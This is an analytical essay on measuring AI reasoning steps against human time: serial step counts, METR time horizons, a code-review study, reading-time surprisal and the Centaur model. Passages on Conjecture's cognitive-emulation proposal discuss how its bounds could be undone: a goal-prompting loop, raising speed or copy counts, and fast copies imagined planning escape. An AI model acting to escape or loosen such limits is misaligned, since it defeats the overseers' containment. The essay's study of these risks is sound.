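| Serial steps | 122,000 | 450,000 | 3.7 |
| Serial steps per second | 6,100 | 200 | about 30 |

By this count, the model takes about a quarter as many steps as a person and completes them about 30 times as fast, so most of the gap in time comes from its faster steps.

The calculation is very crude, and other reasonable choices change the answer a lot. Each layer contains several operations in sequence. If there are four, the model makes 488,000 serial steps, slightly more than the typist, and the compression disappears. But neurons may also work faster than Feldman and Ballard's rule implies. An engineer who works on AI hardware, commenting on a post about how fast AIs think, assumed about 1,000 steps a second. That would give the typist 2.25 million steps, 18 times as many as the model, counting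 one step per layer.

Typing time is also a poor measure of how long writing takes. Someone composing the report might take four hours, or 2.9 million steps at 200 steps a second. But a reasoning model might write 20,000 tokens of chain of thought before starting the report, which would bring its total to 1.3 million steps.

None of these figures measures how much happens in parallel within a step. Kimi K2 uses about 30 billion parameters in every forward pass, and the brain has billions of neurons working at once. The example shows only that a hundredfold difference in clock time need not mean a hundredfold difference in the length of the reasoning.

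The same count is more informative about very short answers. A one-token answer takes 61 layers, about as many serial steps as a person makes in a third of a second. A person can recognise a face in that time but can hardly evaluate a study. If a model gives a good verdict on a study in one token, it has probably recognised something or done a lot of computation in parallel, because 61 serial steps are too few for a long argument.

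*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (Erdil, 2024) argues that a chip's clock speed is a poor measure of how fast an AI thinks, because a single tick does no useful work. People sometimes conclude that AIs think millions of times faster than humans because a graphics chip ticks about a billion times a second and a neuron fires at most about a hundred times. Erdil estimated that a matrix multiplication that uses the chip well takes about 100 microseconds. A large model needs about 200 of them in a row for each token, which comes to 20 milliseconds, or 50 tokens a second.

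Specialised hardware soon beat that figure. The Branwen essay cites a 2025 demonstration in which a Llama model with 70 billion parameters produced 1,500 tokens a second on Cerebras chips. At that speed the model writes the report in 1.3 seconds, about 1,700 times faster than the typist. Each token still passes through all 80 of the model's layers, so the report takes 160,000 layer passes, as it would on a slow chip.

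Erdil went further and denied that current models think faster than people in any meaningful sense. By his estimate, the brain does the equivalent of a million billion arithmetic operations a second, enough to run a large language model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. This comparison of total capacity is a fair answer to anyone who thinks a faster clock means a more powerful mind, but it doesn't help the editor who has to read what the model wrote. As a commenter replied, people care about how fast a system can solve things.

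### Whether a faster mind is a different mind

If a speed-up leaves every reasoning step unchanged, one might expect it to make no difference to safety. In a 1993 essay, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge raised a related doubt by asking whether a dog's mind, running at very high speed, would reach any human insight in a thousand years of dog life. The philosopher Nick Bostrom nevertheless counted speed as one form of superintelligence in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describing a "speed superintelligence" that can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. He suggested that a mind running 10,000 times as fast as a person's could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.

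How much a mind gains from speed depends on how well it uses the extra steps. People's work accumulates because they can write down a result, check it and build on it the next day. A dog can't do these things, however much time it has.

In the comments under Erdil's post, one participant pointed out that in 1997 a chess program on an ordinary computer could match the best players if it had far more time than they did. Another replied that when both sides had plenty of time, people had historically gained more from it, because they studied the important lines deeply while programs spread their search over a rapidly growing number of positions. If this is correct, speeding up a grandmaster would have been worth more than speeding up a 1990s chess program. That is awkward for cognitive emulation, because the better a system copies human reasoning, the more it should gain from running fast.

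Fast thinking doesn't speed up the rest of the world. The engineer who commented on Erdil's post noted that cameras and robot limbs can't keep up with a mind a million times faster than ours, and that research often has to wait for physical events. A trial of iron supplements takes months, however quickly someone analyses the results. Speed makes the most difference in work that needs little besides a computer, such as mathematics, programming or writing.

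Speed also matters in contests, even without better thinking. The Branwen essay describes a robot hand that always wins at rock-paper-scissors because it sees the opponent's hand forming and responds in time. In financial markets, a trader who is a nanosecond faster may win most of the trades. Opponents would lose to such a system even if its steps were simple and entirely readable.

A commenter on Conjecture's proposal argued that running one human-like system at human speed seems to offer a company little that it couldn't get by hiring someone, but that running a thousand of them at a thousand times normal speed means running "some completely different AI system". Together, the thousand copies would do a thousand years of uninterrupted human thinking in under nine hours. Each copy would do only one of those years, so the group would be better at work that it could divide up than at work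 in which every result depends on the last.

The commenter expected "internal optimisation pressures" in such a system to lead to dangerous goals, but did not explain where those pressures would come from. Speed can't be the source by itself, since every copy takes the same steps as before. Selection is a more likely source. Suppose a thousand copies each draft a report and a program keeps the one that readers rate highest. Each step is the same as before, but the system as a whole now searches for whatever gets high ratings, which is the kind of optimisation on results that Ought wanted to avoid. Speed and copying make such a search easy. A designer who never selects outputs by their ratings avoids that problem, however fast the copies run.

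Another commenter imagined the copies as a civilisation with thousands of years to plan its escape, but one that would be less dangerous if it kept something like human values. It is a large assumption that it would keep them. Conjecture didn't expect the system to have human values, and based its case on people's ability to understand and contain it.

Conjecture conceded in a footnote that human thinking isn't especially robust in extreme conditions, and gave 100,000 years of self-improvement as an example. Speed alone could quickly take a system beyond the conditions in which people have experience of human thinking, even if it copied human steps perfectly. At a thousand times human speed, a century of thought takes about five weeks, and nobody knows how a person would reason after a century without sleep or company.

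In a 2023 podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?*, Conjecture's chief executive, Connor Leahy, said he wanted a CoEm to let a person work like 1,001 AGIs rather than turn that person into one AGI a thousand times smarter. He also proposed that a CoEm shouldn't be able to invent any technology that the mathematician John von Neumann couldn't have invented.

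That limit is hard to apply without saying how long von Neumann would have had, or how many copies of him there were. Leahy argued in the same interview that most science happens on paper, between people and in institutions, and much less in the mind of a lone genius. If he's right, a thousand von Neumanns working together for centuries could invent things that none of them could have invented alone.

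Leahy thought that a thousand copies of an emotionless von Neumann, each able to reason ten times as fast as a person, would probably be enough to destroy the world, or at least to start a third world war. A CoEm was supposed to differ by having no goals of its own, because a person would supply them. But he also told Clearer Thinking that this safeguard would be easy to break. Someone could put the system in a loop that keeps prompting it towards a goal, as AutoGPT did with OpenAI's GPT-4, and this would remove the limit on what it might do.

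He had made an even plainer admission that April in another podcast interview, Future of Life Institute's *Connor Leahy on AGI and Cognitive Emulation* (2023). Leahy expected that anyone with a CoEm could make it superhumanly intelligent just by "changing variables", and said that the safety argument would then fail and people would die. Speed and the number of copies are among the easiest settings to change. Although a defender could say that a faster system is no more intelligent, the examples above suggest that changing these settings can have much the same effect. If changing a setting can undo the bound, safety depends on who controls that setting.

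### Code review at twice the pace

Like the small magazine whose editor read every article, many schemes that the swap test covers depend on how fast people work, though nobody has written that down. In software, for example, programmers submit each change as a *pull request*, which a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the product. This works as long as people don't write code much faster than their colleagues can read it.

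*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a medium-sized software company that sped up the writing of code. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. To estimate AI's effect, they compared the change in each developer's output after adopting the tools with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same.

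A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. The company came close to its target in April 2026, by which time it labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the increase. The added pull requests were also larger than before, so developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces.

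The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. Within months of the announcement, automated reviewers covered more pull requests than people did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. Yet developers later had to undo changes at about the same rate as before, and the number of later fixes stayed flat.

The company kept its developers and gave them AI tools, which brought knowledge as well as speed, so this isn't a clean swap test. Developers also chose when to adopt the tools, so He, Agarwal and colleagues consider the exact size of the effect uncertain. The company paid for unlimited AI use, which makes it an unusually favourable case for large gains.

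Even so, the scheme changed noticeably when output had only doubled, a tiny increase compared with the hundredfold difference in the report example. It is less clear whether the scheme broke. The steady rate of undone changes suggests that the code did not get much worse, but that rate includes only faults that someone noticed. Code review is also meant to spread knowledge of the code among colleagues, and an approval without comment probably does little for that. The company seems to have failed the swap test if the test forbids any drastic change in how a scheme works, but it may have passed if the test forbids only a drop in the quality of the product.

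*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) has broader figures, from 224 organisations with AI projects. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and this share hardly changed over the period. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI, but the gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor. For contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the share fell from about 50% in early 2024, before AI agents were writing code, to below 30%. Their share was already lower than other contributors' before the agents arrived, so automation can't explain the whole difference.

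Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on every kind of pull request, including those with no trace of AI. Having so much fast work to review may leave them less attention for everything else. If so, an organisation couldn't protect its slower, human-written work just by leaving it alone.

### Capping the pace from outside

A defender of cognitive emulation can reply that pace is easy to control. If the magazine's editor can't read forty articles before lunch, the system can deliver one a day. A pure speed-up, unlike compression, leaves every step intact, so adding a delay can undo its effect on the people around the system. Researchers already slow down game-playing programs that can win through sheer speed of control. The Branwen essay mentions AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft, as an example.

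Limiting an AI to human speed may have been part of Conjecture's thinking from early on. The commenter who posed the dilemma about a thousand copies said that someone from the company had described a system that would be "safe to run at a human speed". This account is second-hand, but it fits the rest of the proposal, which already accepted slower progress for the sake of safety. Another commenter thought the idea might make a simple law, under which an AI could do nothing that "you couldn't pay an employee to do". A speed limit would fit into such a law.

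Limiting how often a system delivers work, however, does not limit how much work it does. At 20 seconds an article, a system that delivers one article a day has time to write 4,320 drafts and keep the one most likely to attract readers. The editor can once again read every published article, but nobody reads the other 4,319 drafts. Bringing the work back to a human scale would also require limits on the number of tokens and copies. Designers can build such limits into a system, though they reduce its performance somewhat.

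The harder problem is that the people who run a fast system usually want it to be fast. The software company measured success by the number of completed pull requests and did not limit its use of AI. A trading firm that slowed its own system would lose money to rivals that did not, so a cap on trading systems would have to apply to every firm. The commenter's dilemma about hiring also applies here, though less strongly than the commenter claimed. A capped system might still be cheaper than an employee, know more and be available at night, but its owner would know that it could do far more work without the cap.

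A cap on speed also doesn't stop a model from compressing its reasoning. If a model has learned to judge a study in one forward pass, its owner can delay the verdict for as long as a careful person would have taken, but the reviewer still receives only the word "exclude" and can't tell whether the study failed on its method, its participants or its risk of bias.

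## Whether human working time can measure a model's step

A designer who wants to limit how much reasoning a model does in one call needs a way to measure it. Counting tokens doesn't work, because a single word such as "exclude" can be the result of a long judgement. The most common measure is the time a person would need for the same task. Checking whether a study was a randomised trial might then count as a two-minute step, and working out whether someone should take iron might count as a six-hour step, even if the model spends a few seconds on each.

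In 2023 the AI researcher Richard Ngo generalised this idea by defining a *t-AGI* as a system that outperforms most experts at most kinds of mental work when each expert gets time t per task. A one-second AGI would have to beat experts at recognising objects or answering trivia, a one-hour AGI at writing short articles or giving legal opinions, and a one-month AGI at supervising large projects. Ngo thought the systems of 2023 were one-second AGIs and close to being one-minute AGIs. The time limit applies only to the experts. Ngo set aside how long the AI runs and how many copies are used, because he expected the main obstacle to be whether an AI could do a task at all.

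A designer could turn Ngo's definition into a limit, under which no call may do more than an expert could do in, say, ten minutes. Applying the limit requires data on how long people take to do tasks. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, has the best-known collection.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR assembled 228 self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which a program can score as passed or failed. It pays skilled professionals to do them as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task.

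An AI agent, which is a model running in a loop that lets it use tools and see the results, then tries each task several times. METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes people time t, and METR fits h and β to the results. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the *50% time horizon*. The parameter β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 1, the agent should pass 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

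In March, METR (2026) estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included longer and more open-ended tasks. Drawing on reporting by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months.

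Small changes in the method can change these figures a lot. Leaving out the 15% of tasks that are public cut Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model had done very well on a few public optimisation tasks. In another check, METR counted the model as having passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's record, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve became steeper without the few failures on easy tasks.

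The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, so a task that one person finished in two hours could be forty minutes' or six hours' work. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that 29% of the tasks have no valid timing and rely on an expert's estimate instead. Timings are scarcest for long tasks. When METR (2026) introduced the 228-task set in January, it had timings for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

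*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried these uncertainties through the whole calculation. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The trend is therefore much more reliable than the length of any particular task, but a ceiling on step size depends on those lengths.

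A time horizon also describes an agent that may make hundreds of calls, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean one call does 12 hours of work. A 50% success rate is far too low for a step in a longer chain, since even at 80%, ten independent steps would all succeed only about 11% of the time.

One of METR's rules does apply to single calls. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. Similarly, if a model screens 400 abstracts in one call, and a person would need two minutes for each, the call contains 400 small steps rather than one 13-hour step. A reviewer can check any verdict without understanding the others.

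### Whose time counts

The people METR times have about five years' relevant experience on average, but they start each task with little or no background on it. Professionals usually know their own project, remember earlier conversations about it and have worked with the code before. METR therefore thinks its times are probably longer than an expert would need at work, and suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelance contractor could do in two hours.

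Suppose a contractor needs two hours to fix a bug, mostly because she has to read the code first, while the programmer who maintains that code could fix it in ten minutes. Whether the model should be compared with the contractor or the maintainer depends on its training text. A company's private code is as new to the model as it is to the contractor. For a popular open-source project, the training text may have included the code and years of discussion about it, which would make the maintainer the closer comparison. The same kind of repair could therefore count as a two-hour step on the private code and a ten-minute step on the open-source project.

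Ngo wanted to compare AIs with experts because most people have hardly any experience of most tasks. But experts are fast because of earlier work, and timing only their answers leaves that work out. An early objection to t-AGI was that the physicist Edward Witten could answer many questions about string theory in a second, using intuitions that took him years to build. The objector also gave an example from his own work helping to design a new kind of laser sensor. After a month or two of puzzling over the design, he could immediately list what would get better or worse with a weaker laser.

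For a language model, training takes the place of that month. So whether a step looks small depends on whether the person being timed has already done the corresponding learning.

### One question, three sizes

A problem from probability theory shows how large the difference can be. A particle starts at one point of an infinite three-dimensional grid and keeps moving at random to one of the six neighbouring points. The probability that it ever returns to its starting point is about 34%.

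A specialist in random walks remembers the number and answers in ten seconds. A mathematics graduate who has never seen the problem might derive it in three hours. Let p be the chance of returning. Each time the particle is at its starting point, it has the same chance p of coming back again, so the expected number of visits, counting the start as the first, is

G = 1 + p + p² + p³ + … = 1/(1 − p).

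The graduate can also find G by adding up the chances that the particle is at the starting point after no moves, one move, two moves and so on. A standard technique turns that sum into an integral, which a computer evaluates as about 1.516. Therefore

p = 1 − 1/1.516 ≈ 0.34.

A layperson who last studied mathematics at school would first have to learn some probability theory and calculus. Suppose this takes three weeks of full-time work, or 120 hours.

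A model answers "about 34%" in one call. Measured by human working time, this step takes ten seconds for the specialist, three hours for the graduate and 120 hours for the layperson. A ten-minute ceiling would allow the call if the designer used the specialist's time and forbid it if the designer used the graduate's, though the model did the same thing in both cases.

The choice is open to abuse, or at least to wishful thinking. For almost any fact a model can recall, some specialist knows it by heart. A designer who picks a new specialist for every call can therefore make nearly all the calls look like ten-second steps, even though no single person could do more than a few of them that fast.

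### What people find long and models find hard

Fixing one reference person would remove that freedom, but it wouldn't make human time a good guide to what models can do. Using METR's data for 26 AIs, Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task was for the AIs from the pattern of successes and failures, then fitted a flexible curve relating that difficulty to human time. Longer tasks were clearly harder overall, but the curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier for an AI than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

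The flat stretch is a problem because a designer who wants steps that people can follow would probably choose lengths in that range. Lowering the ceiling from 30 minutes to 3 would give reviewers less to check at each step but would exclude few tasks that are hard for the model.

Human time also appears to predict AI success better on METR's software tasks than in some other areas. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier work that found only a weak link between the two in video understanding and across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Even within software, a model's success varies widely among tasks of similar length. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Something other than length must distinguish the tasks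 it always passed from those it always failed.

Data from real work show the same unevenness. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The improvement may partly reflect better choices about what to delegate, since the mix of tasks changed over those months.

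Success varied much more with the kind of work than with its length. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of the complex coding tasks for inference, the work of running a finished model for its users. The gap was 54 percentage points, compared with 11 between the two groups of task lengths. Length could explain some of the larger gap if the inference tasks typically took people longer. But if success fell only 11 points with each doubling of length, the inference tasks would have to be many times as long to explain all of it.

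If three hours stands for the shorter group and six for the longer one, METR's formula converts success rates of 46% and 35% into a rough 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 20 minutes for this work. Agents now reach a horizon of a full working week on tasks in METR's set, but those tasks are much tidier, with complete instructions and automatic scoring. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, made a similar comparison at 80% success and found that horizons projected from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal data supported, and 41 times as long as Google's. He projected the horizons by converting scores on a general index of AI capabilities, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but the gap is too large for the conversion to explain all of it.

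Earlier in the year, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI needed at least one human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. An agent that finishes such a task may have taken several shorter steps that people could inspect along the way, rather than a single six-hour step.

Some tasks that take people little time remain hard for models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in a test from METR's November update. Scoring an argument presumably takes a person much less time than the week-long programming tasks that models can now do. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Researchers call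 this unevenness *jaggedness*. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring a separate profile of strengths and weaknesses for each model.

A limit in human minutes is therefore a poor way to bound what a model can do, which was one of Conjecture's two aims. It is better suited to the other, keeping the system understandable, because the time a person would need roughly indicates how much work the reviewer can't see. If a call returns only a verdict that would have taken the reviewer six hours to reach, she has a lot to reconstruct, whether or not the step was hard for the model.

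### Stating the person, the tools and the time

METR (2026) acknowledged in July that its time-horizon method doesn't fully specify what resources people or agents may use, such as computing power for experiments, calendar time or the number of times they may check their score. It proposed measuring in dollars instead. An agent's *expenditure horizon* is the budget at which the agent and a person would make equal progress. METR tried this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that each 1% improvement cost roughly $2,500 in human labour, and the agents' horizons ranged from $0 to about $3,000.

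Money is a sensible unit for a laboratory choosing between hiring people and running agents. It is less useful for measuring the size of a reasoning step, because $2,500 could buy a few hours of a leading specialist's time or several weeks of a beginner's. A more informative description would specify a reference person, the tools that person may use and the time they would need. For the random-walk question, that description might look like this.

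| Reference person | Tools | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist in random walks | None | 10 seconds |
| Mathematics graduate | Paper and a computer, but no internet | 3 hours |
| Layperson | Textbooks and a computer | 120 hours |
| Layperson | Search engine | 2 minutes |

The last two rows describe the same person, but their times differ by a factor of 3,600. A search engine helps so much here because this question, unlike those in GPQA, contains the words to search for. A designer who wrote only "layperson, 120 hours" or "layperson, 2 minutes" would give a very misleading idea of the step.

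All four rows are correct, so the designer still has to choose one. The best reference person is probably whoever will review the step, with the tools they will have during the review. If the graduate reviews the random-walk answer without the internet, it is a three-hour step for this system, even if a specialist elsewhere could have answered at once. Keeping the same reviewer for every step also prevents the designer from bringing in a new specialist each time.

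Some calls need more than one reviewer. A call about iron supplements might combine a statistical judgement with knowledge of stomach acid and a trial report in Portuguese. The reference could be a team, much as Ngo extended his definition to groups of n people who work together for time t. But if a step needs three specialists, listing their separate times would leave out the time they'd need to explain things to one another, which may be the hardest part to estimate.

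The time needed to check an answer should be recorded separately from the time needed to produce it. The graduate could test "about 34%" in perhaps ten minutes by writing a program that simulates 100,000 particles and counts how many return. If the model had supplied the derivation, she could follow that instead and would also learn why the answer is right. A step that would take her three hours to do but ten minutes to check is much easier to supervise than one she can check only by repeating the work.

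Even a complete description of this kind covers only the task and the person, so it doesn't show how the model got its answer. The model may have recalled the 34%, as the specialist did, or worked it out, as the graduate did. One test is to make each vertical move ten times as likely as each horizontal one. The particle then returns more than half the time. The specialist hasn't memorized the answer to this version, but she knows which integral to change and might need twenty minutes. If the model still says 34%, it was probably relying on recall. If it gives the correct new figure at once, without writing anything down, then neither the specialist's ten seconds nor the graduate's three hours describes what it did.

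## What experiments show about how human-like the processing is

A correct answer doesn't show how a model reached it, so researchers look for other evidence of how human-like its processing is. They can compare which words people and models predict poorly, which choices they make, how long they spend on each problem and the words they produce while working. In a few cases they can also trace the computation inside the network.

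### Reading times and surprisal

People read predictable words faster than unexpected ones. In a *self-paced reading* experiment, each press of a key reveals the next word, and a computer records the time between presses. Other experiments use eye tracking to measure how long readers look at each word. To explain these times, psychologists need to know how predictable each word was. They can get this from a language model's next-token probabilities.

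The *surprisal* of a word is the negative logarithm of its probability given the words before it:

S(w) = −log₂ P(w | earlier words)

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2026) uses the example of a sentence that begins "Elvis Presley was born in the city of" and ends with "Tupelo". Suppose a fan gives "Tupelo" a probability of 80%, and a guesser gives it one in a thousand. The surprisal is −log₂ 0.8 ≈ 0.3 bits for the fan and −log₂ 0.001 ≈ 10 bits for the guesser. If every bit added 4 milliseconds of reading time, the guesser would spend about 39 milliseconds longer on the word.

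Until about 2022, models that were better at predicting the next word were also better at predicting how long people would take to read it. *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (Oh and Schuler, 2022) reported the opposite for newer models. The study tested 17 models from three families, with 124 million to 66 billion parameters. It compared their predictions with reading times from 181 people who read ten stories at their own pace, and from ten people who read 67 newspaper editorials while a device tracked their eyes.

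Oh and Schuler first predicted the reading times from simple properties such as a word's length and its position in the sentence. They then added a model's surprisal values and measured how much the prediction improved. In all three families, the improvement shrank as the models got larger.

The larger models' surprisal values also led to predictions that people would read names, and nouns and adjectives in general, faster than they really did. A large model that has seen "Tupelo" after "Elvis Presley was born in" many times can predict the word, as a fan could, but most of the readers in the experiment could not.

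These comparisons did not show whether the cause was the size of the models or the amount of training text. Among models of similar size, the OPT family predicted human reading times better than the GPT-2 family, although it was trained on about twelve times as much text. In *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, Oh (2023) varied model size and training text systematically. Most models predicted reading times best after about two billion tokens of training, and then their predictions began to get worse. Oh concludes that the huge amount of training data is the main reason large models fit poorly.

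Two billion tokens is about 1.5 billion words, or roughly two-thirds of what a person could read in a lifetime of eight-hour days, the comparison used earlier for Kimi K2's training. The match is partly a coincidence, since people need far less text to learn a language. Oh and Linzen estimate that a typical English-speaking child has experienced at most 100 million words by age 12. Kimi K2's training text was still more than 7,000 times as long as the two billion tokens that gave the best fit.

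### An expert in everything

Reading times are therefore evidence about knowledge but not about speed, because researchers use the model's probabilities and ignore how long it took to compute them.

It is less clear that they reveal a different process. A historian of rock music would also expect "Tupelo", and we wouldn't conclude that she reads by an inhuman method. One could argue that a large model processes text as an expert does, but with expertise in every field. Some evidence supports this. Oh and Linzen cite an experiment by Škrjanec and Demberg in which training a model on some biology and physics textbooks made it better at predicting how people with expertise in those fields read. But too much of this training made the fit worse, which suggests that the model had learned the material better than the experts had.

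Familiarity with particular wording may have a similar effect. People can finish the idiom "spill the beans", but a model has probably stored many more such phrases, from more dialects and kinds of writing, than any one person has. It may also have stored whole documents word for word, such as the Declaration of Independence. Models can sometimes memorise a passage after seeing it only a few times. Oh and Linzen present the idea about idioms as a hypothesis, and describe the evidence on names as preliminary and correlational because no experiment had checked which readers knew which facts.

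### Remembering every word of the prompt

Oh and Linzen's other explanation concerns memory of the text being read. A transformer's attention can reach any earlier word in its context window, the text it can take in at once, and those words do not fade with time. The window can hold tens of thousands or even millions of words. If a long text repeats a passage, a model gives the repeated words probabilities close to 100%. People predict them much less well, and they speed up less on rereading the passage than they would if they remembered it word for word.

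Memory also affects how people understand a single sentence. In "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt", readers often lose track of which animal did the eating. People also tend to accept "The keys on the table is rusty", because the nearby word "table" interferes with "keys". Language models make far fewer errors of this kind. Many people have to start "The old man the boat" again when they realize that "man" is a verb, but models have only mild trouble with it. Oh and Linzen suggest that a model may be able to keep both readings open at once.

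A model would have every word of its prompt available even if it knew only what a ten-year-old knows and ran at a person's pace, so this ability is separate from its training knowledge and its speed. In the iron review, a trial report might define a group of patients on page 2 and give a result that applies only to them on page 30. A human reviewer could easily miss the connection, while a model could find it in one call. The reviewer could still check it if the model cited both pages.

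Oh and Linzen propose making models more like human readers by training them on less text, which would limit both kinds of memory. They also suggest rewarding a model for giving some probability to words related to the correct one, so that other plausible cities would get almost as much probability as Tupelo. Further training could remove facts that most readers don't know. To limit memory of the text, they suggest making earlier words fade, or using recurrent networks, which have to compress all the earlier text into a fixed-size summary.

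Tests of fading memory have given mixed results. In several experiments, models predicted reading times better when they gave more weight to recent words or could see only a few of them. But in an experiment by Thamma and Heilbron, which Oh and Linzen also cite, a human-like fading memory helped models learn language but made them worse at predicting reading times. One possible reason is that the simple rules researchers have tried, such as letting every word fade at the same rate, don't match how people forget. Oh and Linzen therefore also want new experiments on people. Researchers could ask readers which facts they already knew, or have them read stories that depend on remembering lists of different lengths.

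### Predicting choices in 160 experiments

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, published by Binz, Akata and colleagues in July 2025, introduced Centaur, a model intended to behave like a person across many kinds of choices. The researchers started with the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 and fine-tuned it on 160 psychology experiments written out as text, in which some 60,000 people had made more than 10 million choices. In a typical experiment, a person chooses repeatedly between two slot machines and sees the points won each time. During fine-tuning, Centaur learned to predict only the participants' choices, not the rest of the text. The researchers added new weights equal to 0.15% of Llama's parameters.

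The researchers trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. The score was the average surprisal (calculated with natural logarithms) of the choices people made, so lower is better. For comparison, they scored the original Llama and a set of cognitive models, which are formulas that psychologists designed for particular kinds of task.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive models |
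|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 1.65 | 1.92 | none available |

A score of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of e^(−0.44), or about 64%, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the cognitive models. Centaur's advantage on new participants is modest, but it beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments. When researchers ran simulations in which Centaur's own choices were fed back to it, the model also reproduced some of the variety among people, including different strategies for learning from rewards.

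Centaur also predicted response times. People generally take longer to respond when several options seem about equally good, so Binz and colleagues used the uncertainty in each model's predictions to estimate almost 4 million response times. The estimates accounted for 87% of the variation with Centaur, 75% with Llama and 77% with the cognitive models. These percentages include differences between participants that the statistical method fits separately, so the gaps between the percentages are more informative than the percentages themselves.

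Centaur predicts each choice as a token, which takes one forward pass whether the choice is easy or hard. Its uncertainty can therefore indicate that a person would hesitate even if nothing in the network corresponds to the hesitation. This result shows that Centaur can predict how long people take to choose, but it is weak evidence that Centaur decides as they do.

Binz and colleagues predicted brain activity in 94 people doing one of the tasks, and their predictions were better when they used Centaur's internal vectors than when they used Llama's. This suggests that fine-tuning on choices made the network represent some of the same information as the brain, though the two may use that information differently.

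### Choices without instructions

A model could predict people's choices by following the task as they did, or by picking up regularities in the record of their choices. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2026) tried to separate these possibilities on the four tasks where Centaur had fitted people best. In one task, people decided which trees to plant in a garden, pressing one key to accept a tree and another to reject it.

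Liu and Ding altered Centaur's input in three ways. They removed the instructions but kept the record of what happened on each trial, removed everything except the sequence of keys, or replaced the instructions with an order to output J every time, whatever else the text contained. A person who followed that order would press J throughout, so a model that did the same would be bad at predicting the original participants' choices.

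Centaur still predicted the original participants' choices better than the cognitive models on all four tasks, both without instructions and with the order to output J. When it could see only the sequence of keys, it beat the cognitive models on two tasks. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur doesn't truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial patterns, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their choices. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, by Xie and Zhu, had reached a similar conclusion after removing key information from the instructions.

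The instruction to output J may be a less decisive test than it looks. Centaur had to predict what a participant would do next, and the record showed the participant pressing both keys. A person asked to predict the next key from that record would also do well to ignore the instruction. Centaur did better with the original text than with any altered version, so it was using some of the information that Liu and Ding removed. The test with only the keys is stronger evidence for their view, because nobody could understand a gardening task from a string of letters.

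Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* quotes Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who thought the critique had shifted the burden of proof but had not refuted the wider programme. Centaur's developers did not respond to the magazine's questions before publication.

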